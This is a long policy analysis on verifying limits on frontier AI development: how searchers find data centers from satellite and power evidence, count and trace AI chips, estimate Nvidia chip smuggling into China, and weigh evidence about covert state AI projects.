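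### The desert sites in Xinjiang

In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* reported that Chinese firms intended to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in a group of planned data centers in the deserts of western China. The reporters found the plans in investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. Nobody could legally buy the chips for use in China without an American licence, and the United States had granted none.

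Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes 39 projects, mostly in the regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. About 70% of the capacity (some 80,500 chips) was to go into a single state-owned compound in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. The filings disclosed a surprising amount about the hardware. One company, Nyocor, planned to install 625 servers with eight H100s each, starting with 250.

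By June 2025, at least seven of the projects had started construction or secured tenders, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that Bloomberg confirmed a construction site on the outskirts of Yiwu, with a large solar power tower to supply electricity.

Nobody showed that China had secured the chips, despite the newspaper's headline. The documents contained no explanation of where the chips would come from, and the companies and officials declined to comment. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had gathered 115,000 of them, or that smaller numbers had gone to central sites. Two senior Biden administration officials thought there were about 25,000 banned chips in China. People familiar with the American smuggling investigations doubted that any network could deliver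 over 100,000, but none of them had known about the construction in Xinjiang.

Satellite images could have confirmed that the halls at Yiwu existed and, once the cooling equipment was installed, shown roughly how much power they could use. The servers for 80,500 chips would need about 100 MW. But the same halls could have held a larger number of Nvidia's slower H20 chips, or no chips at all. The other 38 projects would have averaged about 900 chips and little more than a megawatt each, far too small for Epoch AI's inventory. Reporters learned of them because the operators had asked local governments for approval, which an operator determined to stay secret might not do.

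### Why power does not reveal the chips

An analyst who knows a site's power still has to guess its computing capacity. Unless the owner has said which chips are inside, Epoch AI assumes they are the ones the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. The number of chips is then the IT power divided by the power needed per chip, including each chip's share of the power for the server and other equipment.

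The guess matters a lot. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI changed its view of which chips were in a Huawei data center in Wuhu, in eastern China. Its estimate of the site's power barely moved, from 199 to 197 MW, but its estimate of the computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. The group's recent figures for five sites show how widely the ratio varies:

| Site | IT power | Computing capacity | H100e per MW |
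|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, United States | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2, United States | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle, United States | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 790 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 480 |
| Huawei Wuhu, China | 197 MW | 53,000 H100e | 270 |

A megawatt in Abilene supports more than four times as much computing as a megawatt in Wuhu. A Chinese site known only to draw 200 MW might hold between about 50,000 and almost 250,000 H100e, depending on whether it had the best American chips. Images taken before the roof goes on can help a little, because the foundations sometimes show how many rows of cabinets will fit.

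The user is often unknown as well. Epoch AI labels ByteDance the "speculative" owner of the chips at one Ulanqab site, and Meta the "speculative" owner of those at a site in Iowa. Users can also change without any new construction. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all of that site's computing capacity. A searcher relying on images would have kept attributing that capacity to the previous user. Finding out what the chips are computing also requires evidence other than images.

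### Below 100 megawatts

Candidate sites above 100 MW are few enough to check one by one. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 such campuses announced since early 2021, including some that may never open. Below that size, there are far more buildings to check, and each has less equipment outside. The Federation of American Scientists warns that smaller data centers may occupy existing offices or industrial buildings and lack the features that make large ones recognizable.

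Probably a thousand or more data centers worldwide draw between 10 and 50 MW, though the number is hard to estimate. *Compute at Scale* put the number between 10 and 100 MW at about 400, which now looks too low. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China alone had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers in 2023. China officially defines a large data center as one with at least 3,000 cabinets of 2.5 kilowatts, or 7.5 MW. Some of the 633 exceed 50 MW and others probably run half empty, but the worldwide estimate also includes other countries and three years of growth.

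Factories add thousands of other sites with similar power use. Making a tonne of cement, for example, takes roughly 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so a plant producing two million tonnes a year draws about 23 MW on average. The world makes around four billion tonnes a year, the output of 2,000 such plants. A cement kiln is easy to recognise in a photograph, but a searcher with only electricity records would have to rule out every plant.

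At the ratio for Colossus 2, a 50 MW site supports about 59,000 H100e, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks at 40% utilization. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. This implies that computing capacity per megawatt at the largest sites doubles about every two years, so a searcher has to look for ever smaller buildings to find the same amount of computing.

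### Could anyone hide a frontier site?

Epoch AI argues that the largest sites are very hard to hide, so the common comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb, is a poor one. Stargate Abilene covers 3.5 square kilometres and costs some $32 billion. In July 2025 about 3,000 people from several organisations were working there, too many to vet thoroughly. Few countries could supply enough electricity for many such sites. American AI data centers may need up to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, equal to 2.5% of China's generating capacity but about 90% of Britain's.

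Large data centers also take long enough to build that searchers have many chances to find them. According to Epoch AI, the sites in the original inventory need between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. If a monthly review of satellite images had only a one in five chance of noticing such a site, twelve reviews would catch it 93% of the time, provided that the misses were independent. They might not be independent if the analysts were looking for the wrong kind of building.

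Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, so it would fool analysts who look for them. Epoch AI says this design can house tens of thousands of the company's AI chips, but expects it to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. Sites built to avoid notice are a harder problem. Epoch AI's inventory consists mostly of sites whose owners announce their plans, apply for permits and seek investors, so its success in measuring them is only weak evidence about hidden sites.

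I find the argument convincing for a gigawatt site that a searcher is actively looking for.

The argument is weaker for a project that needs much less computing power. A 50 MW building could handle the final training run for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, though the experiments that led to them used much more computing.

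## Counting the world's AI chips and tracing where they went

A searcher who has found a hundred large data centers still needs to know how much computing is somewhere else. Satellite images can't answer this, because they cover only the places where someone has thought to look. The alternative is to start at the factory. A searcher who knows how many AI chips the world has made can subtract the ones at known sites and treat the difference as what it still has to find. This is chip accounting:

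residual compute = compute ever produced − compute retired or destroyed − compute at known sites

Epoch AI's inventory of data centers covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, leaving about 54% unaccounted for. Calculating either share requires knowing the world total.

### A short list of makers

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, which means joining the processor to its memory. A finished chip on its way to Texas or Malaysia therefore normally passes through Taiwanese customs. A searcher can start with the sales of five companies and Taiwan's export records, instead of the tens of thousands of buildings that a satellite search starts with.

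Epoch AI combined customs records with estimates of Chinese production to work out which countries the chips went to. According to its *AI chips*, the United States has received 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022, and China about 10%. China's share of the chips is higher, at about 18%, because it relies more on weaker ones. Counting chips without regard to their speed would therefore overestimate China's share of computing capacity.

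Customs records show which country a chip was shipped to but not which building, and the seller often doesn't know the building either. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) attribute this to American law. It imposes criminal penalties only on exporters who break the rules wilfully, so companies have little reason to investigate their customers more than they must. They recommend that sellers notify the government whenever a controlled chip changes hands. At present, it is much easier to estimate how many chips exist than to trace them.

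### From revenue to a number of chips

Chip designers don't consistently publish exactly how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. For Nvidia, it takes the AI chip revenue the company reports each quarter, divides it among the chip models using executives' comments, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price. If Nvidia earned $40 billion in a quarter from a chip that Epoch AI priced at $40,000, the estimate would be a million chips. If the true price was $36,000, Nvidia would have shipped about 1.11 million, and the estimate would be about 110,000 too low.

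Nvidia has also disclosed some shipments directly, which Epoch AI can use to check its estimates. Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. Known Trainium data centers set a minimum for that count, but the central estimate depends on indirect evidence. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals span about a factor of two.

Chips that no longer work are another source of error. Epoch AI thinks a typical Nvidia chip lasts between three and six years, but it doesn't subtract retired chips from its total, because the stock is growing so fast that few of the chips are old. If total sales grow 2.6-fold a year, chips more than three years old are about 6% of everything ever sold. That share is small enough to ignore in economic analysis, but not in a search that has to account for 98% of the world's chips, because sales records don't show whether an old chip was thrown away or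 kept.

Chinese production is harder to check from outside because chips made in China for Chinese buyers never cross a border. Huawei's Ascend chips come partly from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. Some also came from Taiwan. Grunewald and Fist note that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, was under investigation in 2025 for its part in producing them. Epoch AI also leaves out smaller designers, and its figures for most companies begin only in 2023 or 2024.

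### How many there are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, released in January 2026, put the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. In April, Epoch AI described 660,000 H100 equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million.

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when the first wave of demand after ChatGPT reached the chip makers. The total stock grew 2.6-fold in Epoch AI's latest year of figures. At that rate, it would rise from 22 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 57 million by the end of 2026. Google's chips alone added 2 million H100e in the third quarter.

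If we round the world's stock of AI chips to 50 million H100e, a searcher who misjudged it by 2% would be off by 1 million. The largest AI data center in the world in September 2024, Colossus 1, had about 100,000 H100e, so the searcher could overlook ten data centers of that size. Each could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilization.

The same percentage also stands for more computing every year. At the end of 2025, 2% of the stock was 440,000 H100e.

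### Subtracting one large number from another

An error in the world total matters more as the search becomes more complete. Suppose the searcher estimates a total of 50 million H100e and is sure the true total is within 2% of that, between 49 and 51 million.

| Compute at known sites | Estimated residual | Range of the true residual |
|---|---|---|
| 23 million H100e | 27 million | 26 to 28 million |
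| 45 million | 5 million | 4 to 6 million |
| 49 million | 1 million | 0 to 2 million |

The error stays at 1 million H100e throughout the search. It hardly matters at the start, when much is obviously left to find, but after locating 49 million, the searcher can't tell whether it has finished or has missed twenty clusters the size of the original Colossus 1.

Plan A assumes that 1.5% of existing chips, or 750,000 H100e out of 50 million, stay hidden. The two governments could confirm that no more than this is missing by subtracting the chips they have located from the world total, but they would have to know that total to well within 1.5%. Public estimates are far less accurate than that. Governments could do much better with the chip designers' shipping records, since Nvidia presumably knows how many chips it has sold, but they would still have to work out which chips had broken.

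The searcher would also have to count chips that are in transit or waiting to be installed, because Epoch AI counts chips on delivery. If the stock grows from 22 to 57 million H100e in a year, factories ship about 3 million a month on average. If a chip typically waits a month before someone switches it on, 3 million H100e are in warehouses and on lorries at any time, three times the 2% error in the example. These chips are missing from every list of data centers even though nobody is hiding them. If an agreement stopped new deliveries, this number would fall to zero, so the searcher would get a clearer answer by waiting a few months before the final subtraction.

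### Smuggled chips

The errors described so far can occur without anyone deceiving the searcher. The best public evidence on deception comes from chip smuggling. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It now bans the most advanced ones, but buyers in China have obtained them anyway.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI also estimated that Chinese companies then held about 1.16 million H100e, not counting smuggled chips, according to a newspaper report quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about 36% of the combined 1.82 million, or between 20% and 58% across the interval.

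Epoch AI reached its figure by estimating the same quantity in two ways. The first starts from diversion, the point where a chip leaves the legal supply chain. Epoch AI listed the 2024 and 2025 cases in indictments and press investigations, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave about 530,000 H100e.

The second method starts from resale inside China, where selling banned chips is legal and dealers can advertise. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Epoch AI multiplied an estimated 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 by about 200 to 12,000 chips per dealer a year, then raised the result because some buyers probably import chips without a dealer. This gave about 700,000 H100e.

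Because each input is uncertain, Epoch AI drew values at random from the ranges many times and recorded how the totals varied. It then averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to diversion. The average has a narrower interval than either estimate, but that precision is justified only if the errors in the two methods tend to be different. Five of the documented cases are in both lists, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of the chips that reporters saw on sale in 2025 came from the largest diversion case. These links resemble the dependence between satellite and sales records that makes a capture-recapture estimate unreliable.

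### Why the documented cases stop near 300,000

The cases on Epoch AI's diversion list add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for about 250,000. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through another company. The indictment states explicitly that $510 million worth reached China, and other passages suggest that at least half of the total did. Epoch AI's model uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the value of the servers that reached China.

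The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's data centers and found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000 chips, equal to about 111,000 H100e in computing power, as a possible diversion. Nobody has shown where they are, and the model includes the possibility that none went to China.

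The documented total could be too high, because courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations and some of the chips may have gone elsewhere. Epoch AI still thinks the true figure is almost certainly higher, because the list contains only cases that journalists or prosecutors have made public. How much higher depends mainly on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's central estimate is 25%, so each chip in a genuine case represents four smuggled chips. At 80%, the high end of its range, each would represent 1.25, and at 10%, ten.

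No one has measured this rate for chips. Epoch AI based its central value partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), which it considers more comparable than drug smuggling because investigators can find years of earlier transactions in a company's records. That is reasonable, but chip smugglers may well be better or worse than tax cheats at avoiding attention, and that difference changes the total severalfold.

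Trade statistics provide a separate check, because both countries should record the sale when Malaysia sells a server to China. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of this may be the same hardware that appears in the indictment, so it doesn't necessarily add to the documented total. But the difference suggests that a large flow of servers passed through Malaysia without appearing in its export records.

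### Earlier estimates

Grunewald and Fist estimated for CNAS that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They relied on reports of individual deals and their own search of three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for banned chips. If the sellers' claims about stock were true, those listings alone would amount to about 100,000 H100s. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI converted both to H100e:

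| Smuggled into China, H100e (90% interval) | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | uses CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | no estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years | no estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's figures are higher partly because it assumes smugglers carried newer chips. It thinks that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or similar, compared with 67% in the CNAS estimate, and that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, Nvidia's next generation.

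The three estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a mistake in the CNAS method would affect all three. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for the resale half of its model.

The CNAS researchers had expected smuggling to grow, but by less than they later estimated it did. In October 2023, they thought there was a 50% chance that a concerted smuggling effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. The CNAS paper estimates that eleven times that number were smuggled that year.

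### What smuggling shows about a wider search

The United States wanted to know where these chips were, its own companies designed them, and it could demand records from the sellers. Even so, the best public estimate of how many reached one country ranges from 1.3% to 7.3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If Plan A had begun then, almost all of that range would have exceeded the 1.5% that the plan leaves hidden.

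However, the United States was not trying very hard. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export rules, had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to Grunewald and Fist. In May 2024 it reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers. Smugglers in three reported cases probably made a combined profit of more than twice the bureau's annual budget for enforcing export controls. Intelligence agencies may know more than BIS or Epoch AI, though CNAS thought they should give the problem higher priority.

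The smugglers also had an easier task than someone hiding from a search of every building, because they only had to get chips past customs officers and compliance departments. Once the chips were in China, dealers could sell them openly, and buyers had little reason to disguise their data centers. Chinese law and an agreement between the two countries limited what American investigators could do there. An inspector with a right to enter those data centers could read the chips' serial numbers and would probably find many of the smuggled chips quickly. The smuggling figures therefore don't show how many chips such an inspector would miss.

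They also don't show that China has a hidden project with 660,000 H100e. The New York Times found companies ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time, and the chips probably belong to many firms, most of them doing ordinary commercial work. If one operator held all the chips and linked them well, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under five days.

The smuggling evidence may make a search look too easy, because smugglers had to find customers to make money, and reporters could ask the same questions as a customer. A government that diverted chips before an agreement would not need to advertise them. Epoch AI assumes that about 18% of smuggled chips never pass through a dealer whom a reporter could find, and it has very little evidence about those chips.

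### Owner, location and user

Even when a chip's owner and location are known, someone else may be using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of the strongest AI models don't own the chips they use. At the end of 2025, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity. They rent much of it out, so a searcher who knew exactly what they owned would still have trouble dividing it among projects. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, could have been using the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100 chips. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google splits its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

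The user may also be in a different country from the chips. A Chinese company that rents a data center in Malaysia can send its code and data over the internet and receive the trained model the same way. No hardware enters China, so Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these arrangements, and the chips appear in customs records as Malaysian. Megaspeed sells this kind of service. Since November 2023, American rules have required a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But in April 2026, Epoch AI described renting such chips as generally permitted.

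The case of Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, shows that one project can get chips by more than one route. In July 2026, shortly after Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused it of using banned chips. He said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026)). Kratsios presented this as part of how Moonshot had built K3, but the sentence about Thailand does not name the model, and the word "likely" suggests that the White House had inferred what the chips were for. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of Nvidia disagreed with the accusation.

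In November, Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, 2026). The company also reportedly asked about renting capacity in Europe, including training clusters (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*).

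If the American account is right, a satellite image of the Thai site would have shown an ordinary commercial data center. Customs records would have shown chips going to Thailand, and ownership records would have identified whoever ran the building. The cloud company's customer records could have identified Moonshot, if it rented the chips under its own name.

### The American rule of November 2026

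BIS put a rule into effect on November 19, 2026 that is meant to link data centers to the companies that use them. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that the supplier knows will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. If a data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator must then get a licence. Data centers that already had such customers must get one within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or risk losing access to future chips. The rule also requires a licence for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

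*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would need about ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP and about one year for 10^25. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several that share work over a network.

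Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that overseas data centers serving companies from the listed countries must identify their end users. This may be the most useful part for a searcher, because the United States government could then look up which Chinese companies use which data centers, at least where the operators are honest and have investigated their customers properly.

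The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed, because BIS doesn't think they pose the same threat. But a company could train a language model on the same chips, so someone has to check that it hasn't. The rule also covers only hardware that falls under American law, and its restriction on rented computing applies only to customers from the listed countries. Anyone trying to find every dangerous project would need similar records for customers from all other countries, including American companies renting chips in the United States.

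## Deliberately hidden projects and the evidence that would reveal them

Customer records identify a data center's users only if the customers are honest about who they are. A covert project, one that its operator deliberately hides from the searcher, would try to stay out of those records. It would also avoid the announcements, permits and investor filings that lead analysts to most of the data centers they know about. The searcher then has to rely on weaker evidence, such as an unusual electricity load or a researcher who has stopped publishing. No single sign proves much, so the searcher needs a way to combine signs and a way to interpret finding none.

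### What a covert project still needs

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI research to be harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes. The only bulky things it needs are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few of them.

Electricity use is the most obvious sign. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 MW around the clock, and the electricity company would notice. But many factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The US government has identified 137 such mines in the country, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. A steady load therefore does little more than give the searcher a reason to look at a building more closely.

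A hidden project also has to buy equipment. Its buyers can use front companies and forged documents, but they still trade, ship and bank within legal systems that keep records. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* describes the nonprofit's two-year test of whether public trade and business data could expose nuclear smuggling. Investigators could search the same kinds of data for orders of AI chips, cooling equipment and electrical transformers. A country may also be hiding a project if its known data centers hold far fewer chips than it bought.

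States can also use national technical means, such as satellites and message interception, to observe another state without its consent. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START explicitly allowed these methods and forbade each side to interfere with the other's.

The staff may be the hardest part of a secret project to hide. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills relevant to the most advanced AI research. If several dozen of them left their jobs within a few months and stopped publishing, colleagues would probably notice. Any of them might also reveal the project. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who informs on a government may also need asylum for their whole family.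 Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowers could expose even a project that used many small clusters, which satellites would struggle to find.

This source will become less useful as copies of AI models take over more of the research from people, because a project will then have fewer human researchers who can go missing or defect.

### How much one sign is worth

The strength of a sign depends on how much more often it appears when there is a hidden project than when there isn't. The likelihood ratio measures this:

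likelihood ratio = chance of the sign if the project exists ÷ chance of the sign if it does not

The searcher updates an estimate by multiplying the odds by this ratio. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25.

Cooling towers are a good example. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, 43% of commercial buildings in the United States larger than about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A data center with 10,000 H100e can fit into about 2,000 square metres. If 90% of such data centers have cooling towers, a tower on a small building has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.03, or 30. On a large building the ratio is only about 2, because so many large buildings have towers.

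Even a ratio of 30 may leave the searcher far from certain. If one small building in 10,000 holds an undeclared data center, finding a cooling tower on a building raises the chance to about one in 330. The searcher would need two or three more signs of similar strength, all independent of the tower, to have a good case. Heavy electricity use, for example, would add little, because most buildings with cooling towers use a lot of electricity.

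### A silent year

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a covert project. The government has three independent sources: an informant network, intercepted messages and procurement records. If the project exists, each source has a 50% chance of producing a sign of it within a year. If it doesn't, each has a 5% chance of producing a false sign.

A year passes and none of the three sources produces evidence of the project. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 if the project exists, and 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 0.125 ÷ 0.857, or about 0.146. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.25 by 0.146 gives odds of 0.036, or about a 3.5% chance that the project exists.

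| Sources that produce a sign | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the project exists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.146 | 3.5% |
| One | 2.8 | 41% |
| Two | 53 | 93% |
| All three | 1,000 | 99.6% |

If only one of the three sources shows signs of a project, the project probably doesn't exist, because the other two found nothing. Signs from two sources are nearly conclusive. If the government watched many suspects, false signs would be fairly common. Among fifty innocent organisations, about seven would produce a false sign in at least one source each year.

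The result depends on numbers the government has to guess. If each source had only a 20% chance of noticing a real project, the silent year would lower the estimate from 20% to 13%. The starting estimate matters too, since a more suspicious government that began at 50% would end the year at 13% even with the better sources. Two governments can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to act after the same silence.

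AI may also make false signs more common. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical surveillance cheap but flood it with noise and disinformation, which will make human informants more important. If the chance of a false sign rose from 5% to 25% for each source, a single sign would multiply the odds of a hidden project by 2 instead of 10, before accounting for the sources that showed no sign.

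### When all the sources miss the same project

Independence is the weakest assumption in this example, just as it is when a searcher compares two lists of sites. A state that is good at keeping its messages secret is probably also good at vetting its staff and disguising its purchases.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a covert project, if it exists, is so well hidden that all three sources produce only false signs. Otherwise each source has a 69% chance of producing a sign. The average is still 50% per source, but the absence of signs is now weaker evidence that no project exists, and more years without signs hardly strengthen it.

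| Silent years | Independent sources | 30% chance of a project hidden from all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 7.0% |

After the first year, the government has nearly ruled out a badly hidden project. A well-hidden project would look the same to its three sources as no project, so the estimated probability of a hidden project never falls below 7%, however long no evidence appears. To lower it further, the government needs a new source that might reveal what the other three can't.

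Dependence also weakens positive evidence. If an informant's story reaches the government through three agencies, it may look like three independent signs, which would raise the probability of a hidden project from 20% to 99.6%. If all three agencies are repeating the same story, there is only one sign, with a likelihood ratio of 10, and the probability rises to 71%. That may be enough to justify an investigation, but it is a poor basis for bombing a building.

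### Discovery against the clock

A searcher that eventually finds a project may still find it too late. If the searcher has the same chance *p* of discovering the project each year, and the project needs *T* years to build a dangerous AI, then:

chance that the project finishes undiscovered = (1 − *p*)^*T*

| Yearly chance of discovery | Project needs 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
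| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |

Slowing a project down can help as much as searching harder. A 10% chance per year of discovering a ten-year project gives about the same overall chance of discovery as a 30% chance per year of discovering a three-year project.

The table assumes that every project is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 40% of covert projects are impossible to find and the searcher has a 50% chance each year of finding each of the others. The average chance of finding a project in the first year is still 30%, but 40% of the projects would finish undiscovered after ten years, compared with 3% in the table.

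Governments also have to discover a project at least a year before it finishes if they need a year to confirm the discovery and stop the project. If the chance of discovery is 30% each year, the chance of being too late to stop a three-year project rises from 34% with an immediate response to 49% with a year's delay.

Secret nuclear facilities give some idea of how long discovery can take. Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001. American analysts noticed the building on satellite images but couldn't tell what it was until 2007, when Israel obtained photographs from inside. Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow became public in September 2009, two or three years after the main construction began, though Western intelligence agencies had known about it for some time. Neither facility was operating when its existence became public.

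These two cases can't establish a yearly rate, and they probably make searches look too successful, because nobody can list the facilities that were never found. An AI project may also leave searchers less time. Syria still had no working reactor after six years, whereas a large AI cluster can complete a training run within days of being switched on. A six-year search would finish in time only if the project also needed years of research.

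### How much China could hide

The AI Futures Project made the most detailed public estimate of this kind for Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimates how much computing power China could divert if it began preparing a year before an agreement with the United States. The estimate assumes that both China's diversion and the American effort to prevent it are competent.

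China could acquire an estimated 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The United States might still have weaker evidence, such as one of the signs in the three-source example, and have to decide what to do about it. The 1.5% of hidden compute in *Introducing Plan A* is slightly above the top of this range, so it is a cautious figure.

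The median estimate is 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance that the United States finds the project later. In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

Even a small share of such a large total is a lot of computing power. At 40% utilization, 500,000 H100e would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days.

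| Hidden share of 200 million H100e | Capacity | Time for 10^26 FLOP | IT power at the ratio for Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (low end of the range) | 200,000 H100e | 14 days | 170 MW |
| 0.25% (the scenario) | 500,000 H100e | 6 days | 420 MW |
| 0.75% (the median) | 1.5 million H100e | 2 days | 1,270 MW |
| 1.4% (high end of the range) | 2.8 million H100e | 1 day | 2,370 MW |

The median project would have about as much computing capacity as Colossus 2, and more than twice as much as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

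Keeping so much hardware secret for years would be harder than acquiring it. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a searcher can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e, but hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. A single site with the scenario's 500,000 H100e would be five times as large as that. More efficient chips might halve the power in the table to 210 MW by 2029, but that is still far above the roughly 10 MW at which satellites can reliably detect a site that nobody is hiding.

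*How to Catch a GPU* also estimates that about a million of the 20.2 million chips it counts would remain untraced after a thorough check of sales records. The largest possible hidden cluster would therefore have about a million chips, if one operator had all of them. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is of the same order, but for a later year with far more chips in the world.

### Why the authors expect slow progress

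The covert project is expected to need more than a decade because of the experiments that come before its final six-day training run. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e are available for AI research and development, and the covert project has one two-hundredth of that amount.

How much this slows the project depends on how closely the speed of research follows the amount of computing power. If the two were proportional, a year of progress for the open projects would take the covert project 200 years. If speed rose with the square root of computing power, it would take about 14 years, and with the fourth root, less than four. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the supplement. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much computing power limits AI research, and that researchers who have studied the question disagree.

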